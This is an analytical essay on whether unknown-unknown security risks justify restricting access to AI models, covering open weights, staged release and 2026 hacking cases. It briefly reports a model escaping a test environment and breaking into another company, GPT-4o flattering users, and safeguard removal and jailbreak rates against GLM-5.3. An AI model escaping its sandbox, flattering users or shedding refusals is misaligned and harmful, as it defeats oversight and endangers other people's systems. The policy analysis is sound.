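# Unknown-unknown security risks as an argument for restricting access to AI models

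## What are unknown-unknown security risks, and what does restricting access mean?

An unknown-unknown security risk is a possible harm to people, computer systems or states that decision-makers have not thought of, so they cannot give it a probability of its own. Some people argue for restricting access to powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models on the grounds that a model may have dangerous uses nobody can name in advance, and that a developer who publishes it cannot take it back. Critics answer that no evidence could count against such a claim. "Restricting access" means any step that limits who can use a model or how they can use it, such as holding back a release for some months, serving only vetted customers, or banning publication by law.

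The argument from unknown unknowns is about harms a government has not identified. By contrast, a government that fears a model will help someone build a biological weapon knows which harm to test for and can pay for the tests.

### Four states of knowledge

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight used "risk" only for cases where people know the odds. By that definition, "unknown-unknown risk" is a contradiction, but nearly everyone in the AI debate uses "risk" more loosely to mean any possible harm.

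Known odds come from calculation or from records. We can calculate that a perfect die has a one in six chance of landing on six, but insurers have to count past fires to estimate how many buildings will burn next year. Some security risks have known odds of each kind. A thief who steals a bank card with a random four-digit code and gets three guesses has three chances in ten thousand of guessing the code. A bank that has processed millions of payments knows roughly what share is fraudulent and can treat the loss as a running cost, as the champagne makers in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* did with burst bottles.

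A known unknown is a harm that people have named but whose likelihood or size they don't know. Knight called this "uncertainty", and economists now call it Knightian uncertainty. It usually arises because the situation is too unusual for anyone to count similar cases. Former US defense secretary Donald Rumsfeld gives the extent of Iran's nuclear weapons programme as an example in his memoir, *Known and Unknown*. Knight noticed that people facing a one-off decision of this kind still estimate a probability, and act on it as they would on any other odds. Two analysts can disagree about whether the estimate should be 5 or 30 percent, and each can give reasons.

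Analysts cannot assign a probability to an unknown unknown because they have not identified the event. Rumsfeld's example is the attack of 11 September 2001, in which nineteen hijackers used airliners as guided missiles. In *Dark Speculation*, a proposal for estimating catastrophic harm from AI, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that the most advanced models take analysts past Knightian uncertainty, because analysts cannot list the possible events. They contrast this with medicine, where a regulator may not know how often a new drug will damage the liver, but doctors know what liver damage is and how to test for it. Probability theory requires at least a set of events that someone can describe and tell apart. Knight came close to the idea when he added, almost as an afterthought, occurrences "so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that they hardly count as errors of judgment.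 A century later, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still lists the systematic identification of events with no historical precedent as an unsolved problem.

The fourth state, an undisclosed risk, is a harm that someone has identified but will not describe to the people it affects. A software company puts its customers in this position when it learns of a flaw in its product and keeps quiet until it has a fix. The US government did the same to the public when it restricted access to AI in June 2026 over a concern it did not disclose. To an outsider, an undisclosed risk looks the same as the third state, an unknown unknown, because in both cases an official asks for precautions without naming a danger. Nobody can inspect an unknown unknown, but a judge or legislator with the right clearance could look at the evidence for an undisclosed risk and find it weak.

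### The 2002 briefing

American defence contractors were using the phrase "unknown unknowns" by the late 1960s, and aerospace engineers shortened it to "unk-unks". Rumsfeld heard a variant in the late 1990s from William Graham, a former head of NASA, when both sat on a commission on ballistic missile threats. Members of that commission complained that some intelligence briefers who lacked information about a possible activity concluded that it was not happening, and so misjudged what other countries' missiles could do.

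At a Pentagon press conference on 12 February 2002, a reporter asked Rumsfeld whether there was any evidence that Iraq had tried, or was willing, to supply terrorists with weapons of mass destruction. (Reason's *Errol Morris on Donald Rumsfeld, The Unknown Known, and Evidence-Based Journalism* identifies the reporter as Jim Miklaszewski of NBC.) Reports suggested there was none. According to CNN's transcript, *Pentagon Briefing* (2002), Rumsfeld replied that reports of something not having happened always interested him, because besides the things we know and the things we know we don't know, there are "unknown unknowns; the ones we don't know we don't know". He added that these tend to be the difficult ones.

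One reporter immediately asked whether the Iraqi link was an unknown unknown, and Rumsfeld would not say. Another objected that they had asked whether he knew of evidence, not about something unknowable. Rumsfeld then said he was "aware of a lot of evidence involving Iraq on a lot of subjects", and that it was not for him to judge it in public. Within a few minutes he had moved from unknown unknowns to undisclosed evidence, and his listeners could not tell which was supposed to concern them.

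Errol Morris, who made a documentary about Rumsfeld, wrote that many people thought the reply brilliant but he did not. The reply holds up well as a remark about the limits of knowledge, and the commission's complaint shows why somebody might want to make it, but it evaded the question. The United States invaded Iraq thirteen months after the reply, and its inspectors found no stockpiles of the weapons.

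### Unknown to whom, and when

A harm is unknown only to particular people at a particular time. The September 11 hijackers, for example, knew their own plan. In software, a "zero-day" is a flaw that a program's maker has not yet learned of, though an attacker may have been using it for months. Similarly, a customer, a criminal or a foreign intelligence service may have found a use for an AI model that its developer never thought of.

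Whether a risk counts as an unknown unknown also depends on how finely one describes the harm. Every software maker expects a bug somewhere in the program, which makes it a known unknown, but the particular bug is an unknown unknown. One person can therefore say that nobody could have foreseen an incident, another can say that everybody did, and both can be right at their own level of detail. Much of the disagreement over whether AI models have produced real surprises comes from this difference in detail.

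Whether a harm is unknown can also change over time. Carpenter and colleagues sort catastrophes into those nobody has imagined, those somebody has imagined but which have not occurred, and those that have occurred. Writing down a scenario is enough to move a harm from the first class to the second. Philosophers call being unaware of some possibilities "limited awareness". *Beyond Uncertainty* (Steele and Stefánsson, 2021) starts from the puzzle that new awareness always takes people by surprise, yet they seem to learn in which situations to expect surprises. The argument for restriction depends on people being able to learn this. Someone who says "this model will probably be used in some harmful way I haven't thought of" is making a claim about a class of harms without being able to describe any of them.

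### What open weights are

The AI models discussed here consist of a program and a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Developers set the weights through training, which is very expensive. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run and change the model without the developer's help. A model is called open-weight if its developer lets the public download the weights.

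People often call such models "open source". *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that this term usually overstates how open they are, because many developers withhold the training data or the full code, which outsiders would need to rebuild the model from scratch. For security, the weights matter most, since they are what a user needs to repurpose the model. A licence does little to prevent this. Meta's terms forbade military use of its open-weight models, but the Chinese military allegedly used them anyway.

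Most of the dispute stems from three facts about open weights: nobody can recall released copies, nobody can monitor how people use them, and users can remove the refusals that the developer trained into the model.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares how easily OpenAI could recall two of its models. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, which it ran on its own servers. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous one. OpenAI also published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. If a similar fault had turned up in that model, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and asked everyone to switch. Websites can stop offering a faulty model, which makes it harder to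 find but doesn't remove existing copies. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) describes this as an asymmetry, because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one.

A company that runs its model itself can check who its customers are, watch for signs of abuse and cut people off. When others run the weights on their own machines, the developer doesn't see how the model is used, so it cannot spot a pattern of misuse or trace an incident to its source. Losing this information is worse for harms nobody has imagined than for known ones, because odd patterns of use are one of the few places where an unimagined harm might first show up. However, outsiders can study an open-weight model far more closely than a closed one, and they can also find things the developer missed. Tse and colleagues count independent audits and research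 on the model's internal workings among the benefits of openness.

Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and often add separate filters that screen inputs and outputs. Anyone running the weights can leave the filters out. Removing the trained refusals takes more work, but further training can do it, and Casper and colleagues report thousands of open-weight text models that people have altered this way. They think enough retraining will undo any model's safeguards, and that defenders can at best make this onerous. Retraining a model on harmless material can also remove its refusals by accident. People find prompts that get around the refusals of closed models too, but someone who has the weights can use these other methods as well as such prompts.

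Filtering the training data seems to be a longer-lasting safeguard. Some developers have left out whole fields of science, and users have then found it harder to retrain the model in those fields, although results vary with how the developer filters. This helps somewhat against known dangers but much less against unknown unknowns, because a developer can only leave out what it has thought of leaving out, and Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether unsafe abilities can emerge from data that passed the filter as benign.

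Few people dispute the three facts. Tse and colleagues accept all three in their framework, which was co-written by Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models and so has an incentive to play the facts down. They add the qualification that the largest models need so much computing power and expertise that the danger of misuse comes mainly from well-resourced actors. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise treats the spread of risk after release as irreversible and the safeguards as relatively easy to remove. People disagree about how much weight to give these facts when nobody can say what the harm would be.

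### The range of access

In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) looked at releases from 2018 to 2022 and described six levels of access that developers can offer, from fully closed to fully open. The main levels compare as follows, arranged by who can use the model.

| Step | Who can use the model | Are copies beyond recall? | Is use beyond monitoring? | Can users remove refusals? |
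|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | The developer's staff | No, unless someone steals the weights | No | Only staff can |
| Vetted users, on the developer's servers | People the developer has chosen | No | No | Not from the weights, though prompts may get round them |
| Public service, on the developer's servers | Anyone who signs up | No | No, though the developer's view is partial | As above, and sometimes through retraining the developer offers |
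| Download for approved users | People the developer has chosen, and anyone they pass it to | Yes, in practice | Yes | Yes |
| Open weights | Anyone with the hardware | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weights, training data and code | Anyone with the hardware | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Access widens gradually down the table, but the developer loses nearly all control at one point, when the weights leave its servers. On these three measures, a public service with millions of users is much closer to internal use than to a download restricted to a few hundred approved researchers. Solaiman calls gated downloads unreliable because a recipient can share a password or send the file on, though she thinks gating still presents some obstacle.

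Companies can miss harmful uses even when they monitor access to a model. A company that offers a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers' software send requests to the model, sees the requests and replies but often knows little about what customers do with the replies. A harmful use could therefore go on for a long time if the requests and replies look ordinary.

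A developer can also move down the table in stages. OpenAI did a version of this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model, publishing four sizes from smallest to largest over nine months while it and outside partners studied possible harms. OpenAI could not recall a size once it was published, but the larger ones were still unreleased. Stability AI tried to start with a hosted service for its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, but the weights leaked after 12 days. Casper and colleagues still favour staged release, partly because it lets a developer watch for unexpected uses and change its plans before the final, irreversible step.

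Every step of restriction has drawbacks. Solaiman notes that when a system is fully closed, only its developer can do research on it, and a few large companies keep the power to decide who gets access. A government's ability to restrict a model, like the developer's, depends on whether the weights are public. If they aren't, it can shut down access by ordering the company to stop serving the model. If they are, it can pressure the websites that host them and discourage law-abiding firms from using them, but it cannot reach the copies on private machines.

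## How does the argument run, and who makes it?

Because nobody can reach the copies on private machines, anyone who wants to guard against a harm they haven't thought of has to act before the weights are out, when they have nothing specific to point to. The argument for acting anyway runs like this:

1. A new model has capabilities that its developer has not found.
2. Testers look only for threats that someone has thought of.
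3. Users will find more uses for the model than the testers did.
4. Nobody can undo the release of a model's weights.
5. Some of what users find may be gravely harmful.
6. So developers or governments should restrict access to the model.

Nobody seems to have published the argument in exactly this form. Its parts come mainly from three papers from 2023 and two documents from 2024, which also discuss specific dangers at length. Steps 1, 3 and 4 are empirical claims. Step 2 is partly conceptual, step 5 mixes an empirical claim with a value judgement, and step 6 doesn't follow without a further value judgement that the list leaves out.

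### The premises

In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues gave the name "Unexpected Capabilities Problem" to the claim that models have undiscovered capabilities. They write that dangerous capabilities "can arise unpredictably and undetected", both during development and after release, and they give two reasons. The first is that a model's skill at a particular task, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Farsi, can jump suddenly, even though its overall error rate falls smoothly as developers add data and computing power. They acknowledge that other researchers dispute these jumps. The second reason, which doesn't depend on the jumps, is that a general-purpose model could be good at so many things that nobody can test for all of them.

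Researchers can also overlook a skill in a model they have had for a long time. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) calls this "capability overhang". Its example is OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which had existed for many months before researchers showed that it did much better on some problems when prompted to reason step by step.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) explain why more testing doesn't close the gap in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. A test can show that a model is able to do a task, but a failure shows only that these testers, using these methods, didn't get it to succeed. Tests therefore put a lower bound on what a model can do, but not an upper bound. For instance, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 percent of the buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error, in one set of security tests.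 When researchers on another project put different software around the same model, it exploited 71 percent at the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly.

That striking result is evidence for a slightly different claim from the one the argument needs. Testers wrote a test for buffer overflows because they were already worried about models exploiting them. They had identified the danger but measured it badly, which makes it a known unknown. Evidence that testers underestimate the skills they look for makes it more plausible that they miss others entirely, but it doesn't show how many they miss or whether any of those are dangerous.

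The claim that testers look only for threats someone has thought of is partly a matter of logic, since writing a test requires some idea of what would count as failing it. Shevlane and colleagues list "unknown threat models" among the limitations of evaluation (a threat model is an account of who might do harm with a system, and how). In a section on "unknown unknown risks", Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluators can investigate only the capabilities they know to look for. They expect this to get harder, because models learn from different material than people do. A language model that had also learned from genomic data, for example, might notice biological threats that humans miss. Some researchers hope to make a model reveal its hidden skills by training it further on examples, but Barnett and Thiergart point out that this doesn't work without examples, and nobody can supply examples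 of a skill nobody has imagined.

Still, the word "only" is too strong. People also explore models without a particular threat in mind, and they may find a danger that nobody had listed. Shevlane and colleagues want developers to give outside researchers access for this kind of work. The logic supports the weaker claim that no set of tests can be known to cover every threat. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that works on the risk of humans losing control of AI, went further in a March 2024 comment to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US agency that was collecting views on open weights. MIRI (2024) wrote that evaluations cover only "an extremely small fraction" of what models may be able to do. It gave no figure, and it is hard to see how anyone could calculate one without knowing everything models can do.

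Users outnumber testers and have years instead of weeks to explore a model, so they will very probably discover abilities that testers missed. Anderljung and colleagues report that users have often got more out of models than the developers expected. They quote Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, as saying that "you have to deploy it to a million people" to discover some of what a model can do. Users also change what a model can do by retraining it, connecting it to search engines and other tools, or building it into larger programs. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) point out that a model's range of behaviour can then shift in ways that are "untestable at the pre-release stage". MIRI likewise warned that wider experimentation "may unlock unexpected capabilities" in a model that seemed harmless when its developer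 released it.

Barnett and Thiergart think testing for misuse can work in principle, but only if testers are better than attackers at drawing out what a model can do. Testers can get that advantage from things attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training or the ability to retrain it. Open weights pose a further problem because they give attackers these things too.

Defenders of open release can also appeal to users' ingenuity. If it takes a million people to find out what a model can do, restricting access also leaves its dangers undiscovered, and many of the people who find a harmful use will report it or build a defence. The argument for restriction therefore depends not only on users finding more uses, but on attackers finding some harmful ones first or still benefiting from them after everyone else has heard of them.

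Both sides agree that released weights cannot be recalled. Even the industry letter that Microsoft (2026) published on its website in defence of open weights acknowledges this. Seger and colleagues call it the lack of an "undo" function, and add that a malicious user who relies on a flaw has good reason not to install the corrected version.

This is true of current technology but could change. MIRI's comment describes research on models that would run only on particular hardware, and on "self-destructing" models, which resist retraining for certain tasks. At present a developer has to specify those tasks in advance, so the method doesn't protect against misuses the developer hasn't thought of. MIRI thinks a version without this limitation could plausibly make it safe to release models that have no dangerous capabilities to begin with.

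The irreversibility argument also applies to releasing weights, not to access in general, because a company can switch off a model that it runs on its own servers. Someone who wants to close a hosted service because of unknown unknowns must also argue that the damage might be done before anyone noticed, or that users might already have obtained something dangerous, such as a working attack on a widely used program.

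The remaining claim is that some of what users find may be gravely harmful. The word "may" makes this nearly impossible to deny, but also too weak to support a restriction, since some of what users find may be wonderful, and nobody can foresee that either. Supporting a restriction requires the stronger claim that harmful discoveries are likely enough and bad enough to outweigh the good ones, and that they go beyond what people can already do with existing tools. Most of the disagreement should be about this stronger claim, which the documents discuss least.

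Shevlane and colleagues at least set a threshold, defining an extreme risk by its scale, for example tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. They don't specify how the harm comes about, so the definition can cover a harm nobody has imagined. They also observe that harm on that scale is hard to cause, and that even determined, well-resourced terrorist groups often fail. This counts against the argument, because an undiscovered use of a model would have to make an enormous difference to an attacker to meet their definition.

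Without some limit, the claim would apply to every model ever trained, so supporters set the limit by general ability. Shevlane and colleagues single out frontier models, meaning the most capable ones that also differ from existing models in scale or design, because a more capable model offers more opportunities for harm and researchers understand a new kind of model less well. Anderljung and colleagues suggested starting with models trained with more than about 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, which was perhaps more than any developer had used by 2023. Both groups use general ability as a proxy for dangers they can't list. That seems reasonable, since a model that can do more things can probably do more harmful things, but it is an assumption, and nobody has measured how well it holds for unknown risks.

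### From "may be harmful" to "should be restricted"

The five premises describe models, testers and users, but the conclusion is about what somebody ought to do. Reaching it requires a principle about how to act when a harm is possible but you can't give it a probability. MIRI offers the principle that developers "should not be allowed to impose extreme risks onto the non-consenting public". Someone who thinks governments should interfere only when they can show a specific danger could accept all five premises and still favour release, and further testing of the model will not settle that disagreement.

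The inference also depends on two facts that aren't in the list. One is that restriction would keep the capability out of the wrong hands. Anderljung and colleagues noted that other developers commonly matched or beat a newly announced result within one or two years. They also noted that when Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model in 2023, people posted the weights online within about a week. If a rival is going to publish an equally capable model in six months, restricting this one delays access to the capability by six months. That delay may be worthwhile if somebody uses it to look for dangers or prepare for them.

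The argument also assumes that restricting access wouldn't do more harm than it prevents. MIRI acknowledged that limiting access carries its own risks because it hampers outside safety research. Some of the flaws those researchers would have found are unknown unknowns too, just as much as the harmful uses people might discover if everyone had access.

### Test, delay or withhold

"Restrict access" can mean a fortnight of extra testing or a permanent ban, and the premises support these to very different degrees.

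The case for wider testing requires the fewest assumptions. If models have hidden capabilities and some of them could be harmful, more testing makes sense whether or not anyone can recall the weights, so even a firm believer in open release can support it. Shevlane and colleagues suggest that regulators or industry standards could set a minimum period for evaluation before release, including time for outsiders. They also want testing to continue after release because of "unanticipated behaviours". Nobody can fully foresee how a model will interact with a complicated world, they argue, so developers should monitor what users do and design new tests around what they see. However, they acknowledge that evaluation will not catch every extreme risk, so some unknown unknowns will remain even with more testing.

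The case for delaying or staging a release relies on the claims that a release cannot be undone and that users are ingenious. Anderljung and colleagues compare such caution to how security researchers keep quiet about a flaw until the company responsible has had time to fix it. They think it may be prudent to keep potentially dangerous capabilities out of open models "until safe deployment is demonstrably feasible". Seger and colleagues recommend that developers not open-source some highly capable models, "at least not initially". Shevlane and colleagues describe deployment as gradual, with the developer exposing the model to more of the world as evidence of its safety builds up.

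A developer could offer the model on its own servers first and publish the weights later. This is probably the best use of the argument's premises, because the million users who might discover a dangerous capability would be looking for it while the developer could still withdraw the model. The protection is incomplete, because users can retrain a hosted model only as far as the developer allows, so some behaviour will show up only after the weights are published.

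Withholding a model indefinitely requires a much stronger assumption, that the developer must be confident of safety before it releases anything. MIRI came close to this when it called for a precedent under which developers of future systems would release weights only if they could be confident that no significant harm would result. In the same comment, it wrote that there was no way to know the true limits of a model's dangerous capabilities. Together, these statements imply that no sufficiently powerful model could meet the standard, at least until the science of evaluation improves. But MIRI did not ask for the standard to apply to every model. It thought that the systems of early 2024 probably posed no catastrophic risk, and it counted the value of outside research as a reason to keep them more open.

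Delay risks becoming a permanent ban that nobody has argued for. If Barnett and Thiergart are right that tests can't establish an upper bound on what a model can do, another year of testing won't help, and a developer waiting for proof that the model hides nothing will wait forever. So anyone who argues for delay should say what would end it. Seger and colleagues say a model may become safe to publish as society grows more resilient and safety methods improve. That is a better stopping point than a clean set of test results, because people can get better at detecting and recovering from attacks without knowing what a particular model can do. But they don't say how much resilience would be enough.

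### Who makes the argument

Most of the people who supplied the argument's premises don't base their own case on unknown unknowns. When Anderljung and colleagues write about unexpected capabilities, they mostly mean familiar dangers appearing in a model that nobody expected to have them. Their examples are chemical and biological weapons, personalised disinformation, cyberattacks and models that evade human control. They go further in one place, saying that safeguards should have the potential to deal with unknown dangerous capabilities as well as known ones. Shevlane and colleagues list nine dangerous capabilities to test for, and mention unknown threat models as a limitation of the tests. Seger and colleagues worry mainly about biological weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure, and MIRI mainly about loss of control, weapons and cyberattacks.

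Barnett and Thiergart's section on unknown unknowns is the purest statement of the idea, but it is about what evaluations can show. They mention open weights elsewhere in the paper, as something that would remove the testers' advantage.

The five documents are also not independent of one another. Markus Anderljung, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, is an author of all three of the 2023 papers, and Barnett and Thiergart worked at MIRI. Some of the other authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic or Microsoft. These companies sell access to models on their own servers, so they have less to lose from limits on open weights than a company that gives its models away. These ties don't make the premises false, but they make agreement among the five documents weaker evidence than it looks.

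More recent writers who discuss unknown unknowns tend not to call for restricting access. In the textbook chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) say that preventing accidents means being able to handle "unknown unknowns" after deployment. They mention chlorofluorocarbons, which manufacturers used in refrigerators and fire extinguishers before anybody knew they damaged the ozone layer. For AI, they recommend ordinary safety engineering, such as several layers of protection, testing and staged deployment.

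Amodei is probably the best-known advocate of caution to use the phrase "unknown unknowns". In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he calls the last section on risks "a catchall for unknown unknowns". The section covers side effects of very fast scientific progress, such as people altering human biology or losing their sense of purpose. He hopes that AI itself will help to anticipate these effects, and he doesn't cite them as a reason to restrict access. He bases his case for caution on threats he can name. Anthropic does the same in its July 2026 position on open weights, which rejects banning them as a category and asks for safety tests of all sufficiently capable models.

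A forum post from February 2026, *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, complains that Amodei's essay never mentions open models. Its author has argued that nobody has a plan for defending against what people do with open models, but the post does not appeal to unknown unknowns. It is about loss of control, biological weapons and government surveillance, and its author does not favour regulating open models today.

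The clearest recent appeal to unnamed dangers came from Meta, which had been one of the loudest supporters of open release. In July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published *Personal Superintelligence*, a short letter about AI that far exceeds human abilities. He wrote that superintelligence will raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta will need to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Fortune (2025) took this to mean that Meta's AI might soon be too powerful to leave open to the world. Zuckerberg didn't say what the concerns were. Meta may have had specific dangers in mind and not disclosed them, or it may have expected trouble of a kind it couldn't describe. It may also have wanted to stop giving its work to competitors. Zuckerberg also promised discoveries that "aren't imaginable today", but he didn't explain how he weighed these unforeseeable benefits against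 the risks.

A year later Zuckerberg had changed his emphasis. Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, from August 2026, names risks including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, and announces that the company will resume releasing some open-source models. Zuckerberg now argues that the long-term answer is to spread capabilities widely and make sure that defenders have more computing power than attackers. This at least addresses unknown unknowns, because defenders can have more computing power without knowing what the attack will be. It works only if the extra computing power helps against the attack that comes, and soon enough. On biological weapons, where he admits there are few precedents, he would change course if harmful examples began to appear. Meta could do that with a model on its own servers, but it could not withdraw weights it had already published.

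## Have AI models caused security harms that nobody foresaw?

In 2026 AI models broke into a company's servers, built working attacks on widely used software and found new weaknesses in cryptography. Some of this surprised the models' developers, but people had been warning about AI hacking for years, so probably none of these events was an unknown unknown.

### What the surprise was about

Almost any event surprises somebody in some respect. A harm can be surprising in its kind, degree, timing or route. It is surprising in kind if nobody had named it beforehand, as with the damage chlorofluorocarbons did to the ozone layer. It is surprising in degree or timing if people had named it but expected less of it or expected it later. It is surprising in route if the harm was familiar but came from a person, a machine or a chain of events that nobody was watching.

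Only a surprise about the kind of harm fits the strict definition of an unknown unknown. However, as with software bugs, the same event can look new or familiar depending on how finely one describes it. A reasonable test is whether someone who had prepared for the predicted harm would have been ready for the event. The novelty of an AI hacker doesn't matter much if ordinary defences against hackers also stop it, but it matters a lot if those defences protect against the wrong kinds of attack, even if somebody had predicted "AI hacking" in general.

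A model's demonstrated abilities are also different from the damage recorded so far. Supporters of restriction can fairly reply that waiting for damage defeats the purpose of restricting access. But testing a model's abilities doesn't show how many attackers will use them or how well defenders will cope.

| Case in 2026 | What was unforeseen | Demonstrated capability | Damage on the public record |
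|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, April | Mainly timing | Building complete attacks on software without human help | Anthropic has found no misuse |
| OpenAI's internal test, July | Route | Escaping a test environment and breaking into another company | Stolen credentials, internal data and private code |
| Z.ai's GLM-5.3, August | Degree, and to some extent timing | Nearly matching Mythos Preview at building attacks | No serious attack publicly attributed to it by early October |
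| Findings in cryptography, November and December | Timing and route, as far as outsiders can tell | New mathematical attacks | None reported |

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The company withheld the model from commercial release and launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders access so they could secure their software (Chmura, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, 2026).

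The worry was about exploits, which are working attacks that use a flaw in a program, for instance to run the attacker's code on another person's computer. A flaw does no harm until somebody builds an exploit for it, which is often harder than finding the flaw. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Anthropic researchers (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), describes Mythos Preview as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish by itself.

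In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated from public evidence that Mythos was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting security flaws. It was unclear how much better the model was at finding them in practice. Someone extrapolating from earlier models would therefore have expected a model this good at exploiting flaws in about November.

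The surprise can be measured in months because researchers had been measuring the skill for some time, which allowed Epoch to draw a trend line. Nobody can draw one for a danger they haven't thought of. The seven-month error is therefore about a known unknown, though it may still be serious for a bank that planned to replace its old software by the autumn.

Testers had also prepared for models better than the ones they had. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models on "cyber ranges", which are simulated computer networks. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that, about a month after the launch, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed one range in six of ten attempts and the other, which no model had solved before, in three of ten. Having a test ready that no model can yet pass is sensible if you expect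 models to improve but don't know when.

It is less clear how much Mythos Preview added to what people could already do. According to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), researchers could already find many of the same bugs without such a model. The security company Aisle claimed in June that its own system was beating Mythos in several tests. This lowers the marginal risk (the extra risk over existing tools), but mostly for finding flaws. It is weak evidence against the claim about exploits, where Epoch saw the jump.

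Anthropic (2026) reviewed cases of misuse from December 2025 to August 2026. All of them involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and it found no malicious activity on Mythos or on Fable, a related model it offers to the public. Anthropic partly credits its safeguards. That may be right, but the result could also mean that attackers didn't need the best model, and the company can count only the misuse it detects.

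Anthropic also observes that many commentators worry about AI producing exploits at scale, whereas the more pronounced risk is that attackers work faster at every stage of an attack and with fewer resources. If so, people were focused on the most dramatic skill while less prominent models did most of the harm. This modestly supports those who distrust lists of named threats, but it doesn't support restricting only the most capable models, since attackers didn't use those.

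### GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3's cyber capability is the best candidate for an unforeseen capability, meaning a skill the developer neither aimed for nor predicted. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 entirely by further training its previous model, GLM-5.2, and announced the new model on 14 August 2026. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports that "cyber capability developed faster than we expected".

GLM-5.3 improved more at using flaws than at finding them. On CyberGym, a set of tests for finding flaws, its score rose from 77.2 to 84.5 percent. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can use flaws, it rose from 24.4 to 54.4 percent. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 76.5 on the same tests. Z.ai ran these tests itself, but Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that the model's ability to develop attack code had more than doubled, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

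*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says that Z.ai deliberately rewarded the model for finding flaws but didn't intend its exploitation score to double. Yet the article also says that the model improved by pursuing available rewards for exploiting vulnerabilities. If the training offered such rewards, Z.ai underestimated how far a skill would grow, rather than discovering one it had never considered. A developer that trains a model to find flaws should also expect it to get better at exploiting them.

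Z.ai also discovered the jump before publishing the weights, while it could still change its plans, by using existing benchmarks for a known danger. Supporters of restriction can reply that those benchmarks existed only because people already feared AI hacking, and that Z.ai would have missed an equally large jump in a skill without a benchmark. I think both arguments are sound. The case gives some support to the claim that models have capabilities their developers haven't found, and it also shows that testing for known threats can uncover more than developers expect.

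Z.ai delayed publishing the model's weights by two weeks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that the company gave selected security partners access in controlled environments while it tested and strengthened its safeguards. On 17 August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with such hacking skills would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape".

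On 29 September, after GLM-5.3's weights were released, Fasano and colleagues compared the model with Mythos Preview (Blanco 2026, *GLM-5.3*). GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. On a separate sample of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4 percent of attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 percent, while GLM-5.2 never did. In another trial, a human expert supervised GLM-5.3 for less than an hour over a day. The model found several previously unknown flaws in a popular browser and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maker.

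The two weeks of work on safeguards seem to have achieved little. Fasano and colleagues got past them 64 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the technique, and within days other people had published versions of the model with the refusals removed. The percentages measure how often the model agreed to help in a simulation, not whether the resulting attacks would have worked.

Anthropic sells a competing closed model, so it has an interest in this comparison. Other testers were less alarmed by the gap but agreed on the direction. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) describes tests by the security firm Irregular, in which GLM-5.3 completed three of thirteen multi-stage attacks at least once. That was the best result Irregular had seen from an open model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a similar but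 not identical assessment. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) estimated that GLM-5.3 trailed the leading US systems by about four months.

The arrival of such a model probably surprised almost no one. Fasano and colleagues write that Anthropic had expected the skill to spread to many other models, and a news report from the week of the announcement was titled *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). The timing also roughly matched measurements by AISI, the UK institute, which had found that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking.

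Blanco reports that when the AI researcher Nathan Lambert looked on 6 October, more than a month after the weights came out, he found little public evidence that anything had changed. Lambert thinks the world would probably have been more or less fine even if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos itself, though with more incidents. In April, he had already complained in *Interconnects* that the backlash against open models after the Mythos announcement "conflates too many general unknowns". He also admits that he has much to learn about cybersecurity and that the real answer will take years.

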